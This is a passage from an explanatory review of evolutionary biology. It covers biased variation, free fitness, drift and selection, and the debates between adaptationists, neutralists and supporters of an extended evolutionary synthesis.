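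After repeated shocks, the network of 300 weights settled more often into arrangements with unusually low energy. The weights can usually reach low-energy arrangements from more starting positions, so they settle into them more often and the springs adjust to them more. The springs' adjustments also reflect which distances between weights tend to occur together. As a result, the network can combine features of earlier arrangements into lower-energy ones that it has never visited.

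Springs that give way end up under less strain, so the team judged every arrangement by the original springs. In eight of ten runs, the final energy was more than three standard deviations below the original network's average, and the median was 3.4 below. If the energies follow the bell curve that Buckley and colleagues used (on a logarithmic scale), the original network would reach an energy as low as the median about once in 3,000 attempts. That is a real improvement, though a few thousand random restarts might match it.

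In another version, stiff springs represented an environment and soft springs represented an organism, and the results were similar. *Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) develops the idea as a mechanism of adaptation separate from natural selection.

The case depends on how we define adaptation. Buckley and colleagues define it as solving a problem better with experience, and by that definition the springs adapt without reproduction or selection. But the problem they solve is always how to reduce strain. Nothing in the mechanism ensures that the least strained state of a gene network or an ecosystem would also help an organism survive. Selection might make the two coincide by favouring organisms in which that state does aid survival. The simulations show that a simple kind of learning can arise in ordinary matter, but they do not show that it has produced any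 trait of a living thing.

### Proposed laws of increasing complexity

Two proposals from 2023 were not limited to particular mechanisms. Abhishek Sharma, Leroy Cronin, Sara Walker and colleagues presented assembly theory as a way to detect and measure selection in any kind of object, living or not. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, where each step can reuse anything already made. The word ABRACADABRA takes seven steps from single letters: AB, ABR, ABRA, ABRAC, ABRACA, ABRACAD, and then adding a second ABRA. Objects that need many steps are unlikely to form often by chance, so under the theory many identical copies of such an object are a sign of selection.

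The other proposal, by Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues, concerns functional information, which measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to perform a function well enough. If one RNA sequence in 1,024 can bind a certain molecule, that function takes 10 bits of functional information, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If only about one in a million can bind it more tightly, the tighter binding takes about 20 bits. They propose a law that functional information increases in any system, including minerals and stars, if many of its arrangements undergo selection for a function.

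Michael Lynch, whose drift barrier appeared earlier, replied to such claims in the journal PNAS. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), he writes that physicists, chemists and geologists have announced new principles of evolution, apparently unaware of the theory biologists already have. He calls assembly theory "a meaningless measure of the origins of complexity" because it leaves out mutation and drift, according to *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025) on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He also rejects the idea that selection inevitably makes organisms more complex. A year earlier, Root-Bernstein had rejected a similar claim in a letter to the same journal, *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity* (2024).

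Lynch's objection is strong if assembly theory claims to explain how complexity arose. The RNA-editing machinery of trypanosomes must have a very high assembly index, and each parasite contains many copies of it, yet it may have become so complex through constructive neutral evolution. A high index could still be useful in the search for life on other planets, where researchers need to know whether something living made a molecule, not which evolutionary process was responsible.

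The law of functional information is harder to refute because it is conditional on selection for a function. Where that selection is the main influence, improvement in the function is unsurprising. But drift can also make the function worse, and the law does not predict how often that happens. Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, keeps the idea of selection for function but refines it with tumours, microbial communities and other systems in mind that persist without clear reproduction or inheritance of their own. In such cases the direction of change depends on which function one measures. A tumour that gets better at evading the immune system gains functional information for that task, while the organ it grows in may lose its ability to function.

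## How the number of ways to build a form competes with its fitness

Selection can act only on forms that mutation has produced, and mutation produces some forms far more often than others. The difference comes from the genotype–phenotype map, which assigns each genetic sequence the form or behaviour it produces. Many sequences usually produce the same form, and the number varies enormously between forms.

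Biologists know this map best for short strands of RNA. A strand folds back on itself as its letters pair up. The pattern of pairs is the strand's shape, or secondary structure, and a computer can predict it from the sequence. There are over a trillion possible strands of 20 letters, and according to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common shape has about ten billion times as many sequences as the rarest. For strands of 100 letters, the estimated ratio is more than 10⁵⁰. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports the same kind of unevenness in models of protein folding and tile self-assembly.

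A toy genome shows how such large ratios can arise. Suppose a genome is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and a form requires particular values at 10 of the positions. The other 90 positions can have any values, so 2⁹⁰ genotypes produce the form. Each additional required value halves that number, so a form that requires particular values at 20 positions is produced by only 2⁸⁰ genotypes, about a thousandth as many.

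### A bias towards simple forms

A form built from repeated parts needs fewer instructions than an irregular one. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues argue that random mutations therefore tend to produce simple and symmetrical forms, whether or not selection favours symmetry. They compare mutation to monkeys at typewriters. A monkey is very unlikely to type 1,000 digits of 0101… by chance. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey only has to type a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times.

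A result from information theory makes the comparison more precise. If P is the chance that a random genotype produces a certain form, then for many kinds of map

P ≤ 2^(−aK − b)

where K estimates the length of the shortest description of the form, and a and b are constants for the whole map. With a = 0.75, which Johnston and colleagues use as an illustration for protein complexes, ten more units of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about 180. Because this is only an upper limit, a simple form may still be rare, but a complex one cannot be common.

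The team first looked at about 34,000 protein complexes from a public archive of protein structures. They measured how complex each one was by counting the different contact surfaces needed to assemble it. A ring of six identical proteins needs only two, one on each side of the protein, while an irregular cluster may need many more. Among complexes of six proteins, the most frequent arrangements had few different surfaces, and symmetrical arrangements were far more common than they are among all possible arrangements.

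That finding alone doesn't exclude selection, since symmetrical complexes might work better. Johnston and colleagues therefore simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together at their edges. The genome specified the tiles, and any shape made of exactly 16 tiles had the highest fitness. More than 13 million shapes qualify. Only 17 look the same after a quarter turn, yet they made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that reached fixation. Selection cannot account for this, because all the 16-tile shapes were equally fit. The shapes' frequencies also closely matched those in a random sample of 100 million genomes.

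The simulation shows that biased variation alone can produce a strong preference for symmetry, but it is weaker evidence about real proteins. Frequency falls with complexity similarly for the tiles and the protein complexes, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that biased variation is the main explanation for both. They admit that such a close match is probably partly due to chance.

RNA allows a more direct test. A database of functional RNA contained 40,554 natural strands of 30 letters, which had 17,603 of about 3 million possible shapes. The absence of the other shapes is weak evidence, because 40,554 strands can have at most 40,554 shapes. Better evidence is that a shape's frequency in the database correlated with its frequency among random sequences (0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match). For strands of 100 letters, sorted into 16 broad groups, the correlation was 0.92. Such close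 agreement is surprising because an RNA molecule's shape often matters to its function.

The third case was a model of the gene network that controls cell division in budding yeast. The team generated five million parameter sets by multiplying each of the model's 156 parameters by a random factor between 0.25 and 2. For each set, they recorded how the concentration of one protein complex rose and fell during the cell cycle. Simple curves were exponentially more common than complex ones, and yeast's actual curve was both the simplest and the most common. However, the team produced every set by varying yeast's own parameters, which may have favoured curves like yeast's.

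Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to matter most for new forms and over long periods. The bias may be weak for a trait such as height, which depends on so many genes that it can usually vary in either direction. They also agree, in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), that asymmetry can be useful, for example in brains. They predict that early forms should be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to simplify forms, citing studies of mammalian teeth and the leaves of flowering plants in support. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the bias in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching figures that a computer draws from a few numerical genes. It also warns that clear evidence from real embryos will be harder to get, because nobody has comparable data on them.

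### The arrival of the frequent

A bias in what mutation produces can also decide which of two useful forms spreads. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculated how long a population waits for a given form. Suppose there are N individuals, each with a sequence of L letters, and each letter mutates with probability μ per generation. The population then produces about NLμ mutants per generation. If a fraction φ of mutations lead to the form, the median wait is

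ln 2 / (NLμφ)

generations. With 100 mutants per generation, a form that one mutation in a thousand produces appears in about 7 generations, and a form that one in a billion produces takes about 7 million. The formula assumes a varied population. If nearly all the members have the same genotype, they mostly produce the same few mutants, and the wait may be longer, but it is still inversely proportional to φ.

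Schaper and Louis checked this with simulated RNA. They started with 100 strands folded into a shape that about 460 million sequences can form. Single mutations to those sequences can produce more than 8,600 other shapes. After two billion generations, 3,705 of these shapes had not appeared.

The chance that a form is the next to spread depends on how often it arises as well as on its advantage. Suppose that form A arises 1,000 times as often as form B, but raises fitness by only 0.1 per cent, against 1 per cent for B. In a large population with one gene copy per individual, a new mutant's chance of fixation is about twice its advantage, so it is 0.002 for each A mutant and 0.02 for each B mutant. Multiplying by how often each form arises, relative to B, gives 2 for A and 0.02 for B. A is therefore 100 times as likely as B to be the first to spread, although B's advantage is ten times as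 large.

Schaper and Louis found this effect in an RNA simulation with two fitter shapes, one of them easier to reach by mutation. The easier one to reach usually became fixed even when the other was much fitter. No single mutation led from one shape to the other, so a population that had reached the more accessible shape could not easily move to the fitter one. The simulations stopped as soon as either shape became fixed, so they don't show how long the less fit one would have lasted.

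### Forty million years of fly wings

If mutation steers evolution in this way, related species should differ mainly in the ways that mutation commonly changes them. Fly wings are good for testing this because researchers can measure exactly where the veins meet. *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution* (Houle, Bolstad and colleagues, 2017) used measurements of more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and their relatives to compare the variation that new mutations produce with the differences between species. The match was unexpectedly strong, with wings having diverged most in the directions in which mutations vary them most.

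*Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* found the same pattern in the fly *Sepsis punctum*, whose last common ancestor with fruit flies lived about 64 million years ago. It measured how much wing shape varies during development in 12 independent directions. This variation predicted how much mutations change wing shape in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* (r² = 0.76, where 1 would be perfect) and, less well, how far fruit-fly species have diverged (r² = 0.38).

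Wings have evolved orders of magnitude more slowly than they would have through mutation and drift without selection, so a shortage of mutations can't be what held them back. This counts against the obvious explanation, that wings can only evolve in the directions for which mutation supplies variation.

Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes that selection on size explains both the match and the slow pace. Many mutations change size and wing shape together. If selection removes those that make the size wrong, it also removes their effects on shape, so shape changes slowly even if shape itself doesn't affect fitness. The changes that remain still follow the directions in which mutations commonly alter the wing.

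Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, had found the same match across more than 900 kinds of fly and 185 million years. They argued that a constraint could explain it only if most genetic variation in wing shape had harmful side effects. They looked for signs of this in 71 genetic lines of *S. punctum* and found no link between wing shape and fitness. This is a problem for Cai's account, which relies on side effects, though weak selection on size over millions of years might not be detectable in 71 lines. The match between mutation and divergence is well established, but it doesn't by itself show that mutation caused the divergence, since Cai's model produces the same match through selection.

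### How fitness and number balance in the long run

Over a long enough time, mutation produces even the rare forms, so the outcome depends on how long the population keeps each of them. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the share of its time that a population spends at genotype i is proportional to fᵢ^ν, where fᵢ is the fitness of the genotype and ν grows with population size. Sella and Hirsh (2005) derived this formula in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* from a close analogy with the physics of heat.

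The derivation depends only on the ratio of two chances of fixation. Take a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene. Because mutations are rare, everyone has genotype i until a mutant with genotype j arises and either disappears or takes over. Such mutants arise at rate Nμ, where μ is the mutation rate between the two genotypes. Each has a chance φ(r) of fixation, where r = fⱼ/fᵢ. The population therefore moves from i to j at rate Nμφ(r), and from j to i at rate Nμφ(1/r).

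In the Moran model, where individuals die and are replaced one at a time, the chance of fixation is

φ(r) = (1 − r⁻¹) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ)

Dividing this by φ(1/r) = (1 − r)/(1 − rᴺ) leaves

φ(r)/φ(1/r) = r^(N−1) = (fⱼ/fᵢ)^(N−1)

If the population spends time at each genotype in proportion to f^(N−1), moves from i to j are exactly as frequent as moves from j to i for every pair of genotypes. The proportions therefore stay constant, so ν is N − 1 in the Moran model.

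Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, showed that the steady state of any model in which moves balance pair by pair must weight each genotype by a power of its fitness, with an exponent ν that depends only on population size. In the Wright–Fisher model the balance is not quite exact, but the formula is a very good approximation with ν = 2(N − 1), or about 2N. The fixation formula given earlier gives the same value when adapted to one gene copy per individual.

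Sella and Hirsh point out that beneficial and harmful substitutions must be equally frequent in this steady state, because every move up in fitness has a matching move down. They note that this contradicts a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory. The balance between damage and repair in proteins, described earlier, is one such steady state.

Suppose that one genotype is 0.1 per cent fitter than 1,000 equally fit alternatives. If each alternative has a fitness of 1, together they have a weight of 1,000, and the fitter genotype has a weight of 1.001^ν. The two weights are equal when ν = ln 1,000 / ln 1.001, or about 6,900, which corresponds to a population of about 3,450 in the Wright–Fisher model.

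| Population size | Time at the fitter genotype | Time at the 1,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 95% |
| 3,450 | 50% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 4% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost none |

The fitter genotype is more likely than any single alternative at every population size. In a population of 1,000, it is about seven times as likely as each of the 1,000 alternatives, so the alternatives together are much more likely than it is.

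### Free fitness

If n genotypes produce a form, each with fitness f, the population spends time at that form in proportion to n × f^ν. One can also write this as e^(νF), where

F = ln f + (ln n)/ν

F is the form's free fitness, which is the logarithm of its fitness plus a term for its number of genotypes. This term shrinks as the population grows. The name comes from free energy in physics, where 1/ν corresponds to temperature and ln n to entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are available. A small population is like a hot material, which chance keeps away from its lowest-energy state. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence* describes an example in which the most probable form moves away from the fittest as the population shrinks, even though each form's fitness stays the same.

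Only the logarithm of the number of genotypes is weighed against fitness, so a small fitness advantage can offset a very large difference in number. In a population of 10,000, an advantage of about 0.12 per cent balances the ten-billion-fold difference between the most common and rarest shapes of RNA 20 letters long. For 100 letters and a ratio of 10⁵⁰, the advantage needed is about 0.6 per cent. These figures describe the steady state, but the time a population waits for a rare form to appear is proportional to the ratio itself, not its logarithm. A shape that would dominate the steady state may therefore never appear in the history of life. Schaper and Louis stress this difference between their result and free fitness.

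Iwasa (1988), in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution*, had already proved a more general result. Imagine many separate populations evolving under the same conditions, and let πᵢ be the proportion of them at genotype i. For the model described here, Iwasa's free fitness is

Σ πᵢ ln fᵢ − (1/ν) Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ

The first term is the average logarithm of fitness. The second is the entropy, which is larger when the populations are spread over more genotypes. The total never falls and reaches its maximum in the steady state.

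Average fitness can fall while free fitness rises. Suppose that many populations of 1,000 all start at the fitter genotype in the example. Their average log fitness is 0.0010 and their entropy is zero, so their free fitness is 0.0010. In the steady state, fewer than one in a hundred populations still have that genotype. Average log fitness has fallen almost to zero, but free fitness has risen to 0.0035 because the populations have spread over the other genotypes, which increases their entropy.

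In this model, evolution therefore maximises a combination of fitness and the number of available genotypes, and population size sets the balance between them. It comes close to maximising fitness alone only when the population is very large. This result describes the proportion of many populations found at each genotype, or the share of time one population spends at each genotype over a very long period. Any single population can still move to a less fit genotype at its next substitution.

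The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Mutations must be rare enough for each one to reach fixation or disappear before the next arises in the same stretch of DNA. Manhart and colleagues give a limit of about 1/(LN ln N) mutations per letter per generation for a stretch of L letters. With N = 10,000 and ten letters, this is about one in a million, some 90 times the human mutation rate. With 1,000 letters, the human rate would be slightly too high.
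- Mutation must be as frequent in one direction as in the other. If it isn't, one replaces the count of genotypes by the share of time the population would spend at each genotype without selection. The simple formula still works if those neutral moves also balance pair by pair.
- Recombination must separate the stretch of DNA from its neighbours often enough for selection on them not to affect it.
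- Population size and the fitness of each genotype must stay constant. Rapid fluctuations in size do little harm if one uses the effective population size.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy because the steady state takes so long to reach. At the human mutation rate, a neutral letter changes about once in 80 million generations, and few environments stay the same for that long. The formula is more useful for short sequences with a steady function. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* applies it to the places where proteins attach to DNA to control genes. Biologists can infer how fit each sequence is from how common it is. If one sequence is 20 times as common as another and mutation alone would make them equally common, ν times the difference in log fitness is ln 20, or about 3. This calculation gives only the product of population size and advantage,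 so biologists need a separate estimate of population size to find the advantage.

### Survival of the flattest

When mutation is frequent, a form that tolerates mutations can replace one that is fitter but more fragile. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because they often picture fitness as height in a landscape. The fragile form sits on a higher but narrow peak, where most mutations sharply reduce fitness, and the robust form sits on a lower peak that is broad and flat.

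Suppose that genotypes on the narrow peak leave 10 per cent more offspring than those on the flat one, but 80 per cent of mutations kill their bearers there, against 30 per cent on the flat peak. If each offspring has U new mutations on average, the proportion without a fatal one is e^(−0.8U) on the narrow peak and e^(−0.3U) on the flat one. The numbers of surviving offspring per parent are therefore in the ratio

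1.1e^(−0.8U) : e^(−0.3U)

The two sides are equal when U = ln 1.1 / 0.5, or about 0.19. At 0.01 mutations per offspring, the narrow peak keeps nearly all of its advantage. At one mutation per offspring, which is realistic for some RNA viruses, parents on the flat peak have about 50 per cent more surviving offspring than those on the narrow peak, and their descendants take over.

In Schaper and Louis's RNA simulations, the rarer, fitter shape was also more easily disrupted by mutation, and at high mutation rates it became fixed less often if its advantage was modest. Rare forms are often fragile in this way, because a form with many genotypes usually has many neighbouring sequences that produce the same form. Having many genotypes can therefore both make a form appear sooner and protect its bearers' offspring from harmful mutations.

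The second effect does not depend on drift, so the flat peak would still win in an infinitely large population. Selection favours the type that leaves the most working offspring after mutation, which at high mutation rates may not be the type that leaves the most offspring overall.

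## The dispute over the modern synthesis

Most biologists accept that drift, biased mutation and self-organisation affect evolution. They disagree about how much these processes matter compared with selection, and about whether the modern synthesis gives them enough weight. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who made the most famous attack on explaining everything by selection, still considered selection the most important process.

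### The spandrels of San Marco

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Its great dome rests on rounded arches, and wherever two arches meet they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, who represents a biblical river. A dome on four arches always leaves such spaces, and the artists used them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them.

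Gould and Lewontin think biologists often make the visitor's mistake. Biologists divide an organism into traits and explain each one as the best design for some purpose. If a trait turns out not to be the best, they say that improving it would have made another trait worse. They can then use selection to explain both good and bad features. Gould and Lewontin compare this reasoning to that of Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses exist to carry spectacles.

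Dividing an organism into traits can mislead. Gould and Lewontin describe the human chin, which looks like a separate part, as the product of two regions of growth in the lower jaw, one of which carries the teeth. The chin may therefore have no purpose for a biologist to find.

Gould and Lewontin's fullest example of a failed explanation concerns bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the real male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates the first time, but attacked much less on later occasions. Barash reasoned that a rival is a threat mainly before laying, when he could still father the young. Gould and Lewontin point out that the males may just have recognised the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to a male for the first time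 after laying, but he had not done so.

Another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that males never attacked their mates after inspecting the dummy. The team kept Barash's explanation and suggested that eastern males find it harder to replace a mate and so have to treat her better. They added that any careful study would presumably agree with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin ask what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

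They also object to inferring a trait's origin from its present use. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny arms to get up from the ground, as a museum label suggested, but it inherited them from ancestors with longer arms. The arms may have shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs, which biologists can test by studying how body parts change in proportion to one another. The philosopher Herbert Spencer made a similar mistake about fingerprints. He reasoned that the ridges must protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, but Francis Galton told him that the glands open along the tops of the ridges.

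Drift and by-products are two of the alternatives that Gould and Lewontin want biologists to consider. Another is that several solutions may be equally good. On windy coasts, the West Indian land snail *Cerion* usually has a white, thick, squat shell. It has at least two ways of growing a white shell, two of growing a thick one and three of growing a squat one, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection may explain why the shells are white, thick and squat, but history alone may explain which combination of growth methods occurs on a particular island.

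### The adaptationists' replies

Many biologists protested that they had always accepted drift and constraints. Gould and Lewontin had expected this objection, and replied that biologists admit the alternatives in principle but then treat them as too rare to matter in any actual case.

Other replies defended the search for adaptations by pointing to its results. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr's claim that asking what an organ does had been the basis for every advance in physiology. John Maynard Smith argued that if organisms are fairly well adapted, biologists can usefully calculate the best possible design without believing that nature always achieves it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and warned that features that look badly designed often turn out to be ingenious.

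These replies do little to defend the bluebird studies, which lacked a necessary control. But that flaw doesn't show that looking for a function was a mistake. Gould and Lewontin make a strong case for higher standards of evidence. Their case that by-products are common is weaker, because it rests on selected examples rather than a survey.

### Three kinds of adaptationism

Godfrey-Smith thinks the debate has lasted so long partly because "adaptationism" covers three separate views. A person can consistently hold any one of them without the others.

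Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and variation so plentiful, that one can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed a test: compare a model that includes only selection with one that includes every relevant process. Adaptationism succeeds for a trait if the simpler model predicts it nearly as well, and succeeds in general if this is true of most traits. Critics objected that a model with only drift might do equally well. Godfrey-Smith therefore prefers to compare models of similar complexity that emphasise different processes.

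Comparisons between species also suggest that selection can override a great deal of evolutionary history. Dolphins are more closely related to cows than to sharks but are shaped much more like sharks. Evidence for neutral molecular change counts against empirical adaptationism about DNA sequences but has little bearing on a dolphin's shape.

Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it. This could be true even if selection caused only 1 per cent of molecular change. Neutral evolution does not refute the view, because nobody thinks drift alone builds complex organs such as eyes. Godfrey-Smith suggests that Richard Dawkins usually holds this view, since Dawkins concedes that much evolution may be non-adaptive but calls those parts boring. The view would be refuted by a process other than selection that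 reliably built complex, useful organs, and Gabora and Steel's networks would be a candidate if their claims held up.

It is hard to say what could establish that apparent design is the central problem of biology. Kimura complained that people called his neutral theory unimportant because neutral genes have nothing to do with adaptation, and he answered that science aims to find the truth. Godfrey-Smith accepts that apparent design matters greatly to philosophy and to arguments about religion, but he doubts that this gives it a special status within biology.

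Methodological adaptationism is advice to begin research by looking for good design. Its supporters can point to past successes like Mayr's and to cases where a gap between the calculated optimum and the real animal reveals a hidden constraint. The case for the method is weaker if it often leads researchers to rescue failed explanations, as in the bluebird studies, or if researchers who start from drift or development make faster progress.

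Only empirical adaptationism directly concerns how far evolution maximises fitness. Even that view, as Godfrey-Smith defines it, doesn't require every individual to have the best possible form, since selection can maintain a mixture of types.

### The neglect of drift

Kimura and Michael Lynch accept the mathematics of the modern synthesis but complain that biologists ignore part of it. In *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007), Lynch writes that most evolutionary biologists interpret almost every aspect of living things as adaptive, and that genome sequences and population genetics have made this view untenable. He argues that many features of genomes and genes are hard to explain without drift and mutation.

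Lynch thinks biologists should use the theory they already have. He therefore opposes both strict adaptationism and most calls for a new theory of evolution, including the proposed laws of complexity that he attacked in 2025. His drift barrier relies only on processes that the founders of population genetics had already described.

### Mutation as a source of direction

Arlin Stoltzfus, who proposed constructive neutral evolution, objects to the modern synthesis for a different reason. It holds that each species has a large "gene pool" of small variations from which selection builds adaptations, and that no single variation affects the result. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, argues that this picture fails when evolution has to wait for particular mutations. Selection then lets some mutations spread more easily than others, and the outcome depends partly on which mutations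 occur.

The disagreement depends on where useful alleles come from. In the previous section's example, form A was likely to spread before the fitter form B because mutation produced it far more often. If each had already made up 1 per cent of a large population, B would almost certainly have outcompeted A. So a bias in mutation matters most when populations adapt through new mutations, and much less when they already contain the alleles they need.

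Mutation can also give evolution a direction without drift, as in the scrambled genes of ciliates mentioned earlier. A gene in six pieces has 23,040 possible arrangements, counting both the order and the orientation of the pieces, and only one is unscrambled. Random rearrangements are therefore much more likely to scramble an orderly gene than to restore a scrambled one. Stoltzfus notes that the same would be true if the rearrangements spread by selection, for example because they helped chromosomes separate properly.

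He also objects to calling a lack of suitable mutations a "constraint" on selection, because this assumes that selection would otherwise determine the outcome. "Neo-Darwinism plus excuses is still neo-Darwinism", he writes. Defenders of the synthesis can reply that population genetics has included models of new mutations and their chance of fixation for decades. Stoltzfus agrees, but says that these models came after the synthesis and don't fit its account of what selection does. Part of this dispute is about history, but how often mutation determines the direction of change is an empirical question, and the fly-wing studies show how hard it can be to answer.

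### The extended evolutionary synthesis

In 2014 the journal *Nature* asked two groups of biologists *Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?* Kevin Laland and colleagues answered yes. They proposed an "extended evolutionary synthesis" that treats four phenomena as causes of evolution, where they think the standard theory treats them only as results:

- Developmental bias means that embryos produce some forms more readily than others. In one group of more than 1,000 centipede species, every species has an odd number of leg-bearing segments because of the way the segments develop.
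- Plasticity is an organism's ability to develop differently in different conditions. Laland and colleagues suggest that a useful form often appears first as a response to new conditions, and that genetic changes stabilise it later.
- Niche construction is the way organisms change their own surroundings. Termites build and regulate mounds, which then affect which termites do well.
- Inheritance beyond genes includes behaviour that young animals learn from others, such as nut-cracking in chimpanzees, and epigenetic marks, which are chemical changes that affect how cells use DNA without altering its sequence.

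One of their main examples is the cichlid fish of Lakes Malawi and Tanganyika. The species within each lake are more closely related to each other than to those in the other lake, but both lakes have fish with fleshy lips, fish with bulging foreheads and fish with short, strong jaws. Laland and colleagues think it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had produced all these matches from random variation. But similar food and habitats could favour similar bodies in both lakes, so the resemblance alone can't show how much development contributed. To find that out, biologists would need to measure which body shapes mutations tend to produce in these fish, as they have done for fly wings.

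Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues answered no. They agree that all four phenomena matter and say they study them too. Darwin's last book already described how earthworms alter the soil they live in, which biologists would now call niche construction. In their view, the "standard theory" that Laland's group attacks is a caricature of a field that has changed continually since the 1940s. They describe the four phenomena as "add-ons" to selection, drift, mutation, recombination and the movement of genes between populations. Evolution can happen without the add-ons, although they sometimes alter its course.

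Wray and colleagues also question some of the evidence. Biologists have documented few cases outside the laboratory in which a plastic trait later became genetically fixed, though Wray and colleagues allow that this may reflect a lack of research rather than real rarity. They also knew of no new trait with a purely epigenetic basis.

The charge that the modern synthesis has been caricatured is partly fair. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, a sociological study of the extended synthesis, describes it as a challenge to the tenet that only random mutation and the selection of beneficial traits drive evolution. The modern synthesis has included drift from the start, so that tenet was never its full position. But Laland and colleagues do mention neutral theory. Their complaint is about which processes biologists treat as fundamental, and a list of existing research on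 plasticity doesn't fully answer it.

Supporters of the extended synthesis also differ about how much they want to change. The Royal Society's *Redefining evolutionary biology* (2015), which introduced a longer paper by Laland's group, presents it as another way of thinking that does not replace the traditional one. This modest version is easy to accept but hardly amounts to a new theory. Müller (2017), in *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary*, makes the stronger claim that the extended synthesis differs from the standard theory in its core logic and its predictions. To support that claim, it needs predictions that the standard theory would not also make.

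### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The dispute remains unsettled. Lynch's 2025 paper defends existing theory against physicists and chemists, and Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, defend it against supporters of the extended synthesis who study human evolution. They read nearly all of that literature and report finding many reviews and position papers, but little analysis of biological data and no formal theory. They took up the subject after anonymous reviewers told graduate students that their work was out of date and that the extended synthesis would fix this.

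Roseman and Auerbach prefer the "ongoing synthesis", a loose name for everything biologists have added to evolutionary theory since the 1950s. They argue that it provides models whose predictions researchers can check against data. They also accuse proponents of the extended synthesis in their field of telling adaptationist stories in new words, a criticism similar to the one Gould and Lewontin made of the old theory. Their criticism is serious, but they made the comparison themselves and favoured one side. It also covers only one field, so a lack of results there doesn't show that work on plasticity or niche construction in other species has failed.

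### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected natural selection as a general explanation of traits, but not evolution or common descent. They summarised their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) in *New Scientist*. If two traits always occur together and only one affects fitness, the other "free-rides" on it and both spread. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that selection cannot distinguish the two traits, and conclude that every free-riding trait is a counterexample to the theory of natural selection.

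The main reply uses a distinction that Elliott Sober drew in the 1980s between a trait that spreads and a trait that causes the spread. In a toy where balls fall through a sieve, and the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom. They fall through because they are small, and would still do so if we painted them red. Biologists can often find which trait caused the spread by separating the traits in an experiment or comparing species that have only one of them. When they can't separate the traits, they may not be able to identify the cause, but it doesn't follow that both traits had the same effect. Biologists already knew about free-riding. Darwin wrote about the "correlation of growth", and Gould and Lewontin list such by-products among their alternatives.

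### What the critiques would mean for fitness maximisation

If Kimura and Lynch are right, selection improves organisms only up to a limit set by population size. A trait could still come very close to its best possible state if larger improvements were available, but many small shortfalls across the genome could add up to a substantial one.

Stoltzfus's critique, by contrast, implies that a population could become fitter with every substitution and still end up with a form much worse than the best one, because mutation produced the worse form first. In that case, selection alone would not determine which form evolved, even if the population were large enough for drift to have little effect on either form once it was common.

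If Gould and Lewontin are right, the mistake may be to look for a maximum in each trait separately. An organism might be close to the best that its inherited body plan allows, even though many of its parts have no purpose of their own. Whether it is the best possible depends on which alternatives we count as possible. If we rule out every form that its ancestry and development make difficult, almost any organism will be the best possible, and calling it that is not very informative.

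Of these critiques, the extended synthesis is in some ways the most compatible with the idea that organisms are well adapted. Plasticity and learning can fit an animal to its surroundings within one lifetime, much faster than selection on genes could. But organisms also alter their surroundings, a process called niche construction, and this can change which form is best. A termite well suited to life without a mound may do badly once its relatives have built one, so a population can keep adapting without approaching any fixed maximum.

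Selection can fail to benefit a population even when none of these other processes interferes. Gould and Lewontin describe a hypothetical mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation spreads quickly, but if there is only enough food for the same number of adults, the extra young die and the population is no larger than before. If the extra young also attract a predator, the population may shrink, even though selection still favours the animals that lay more eggs.

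## Whether selection raises the average fitness of a population

A mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays can spread without making the population any larger. Nothing opposes selection in that case, whereas in others drift or a shortage of suitable mutations holds the population back. If a population is large enough for drift not to matter and no new mutations arise, one might still expect selection to raise its average fitness as high as it can go.

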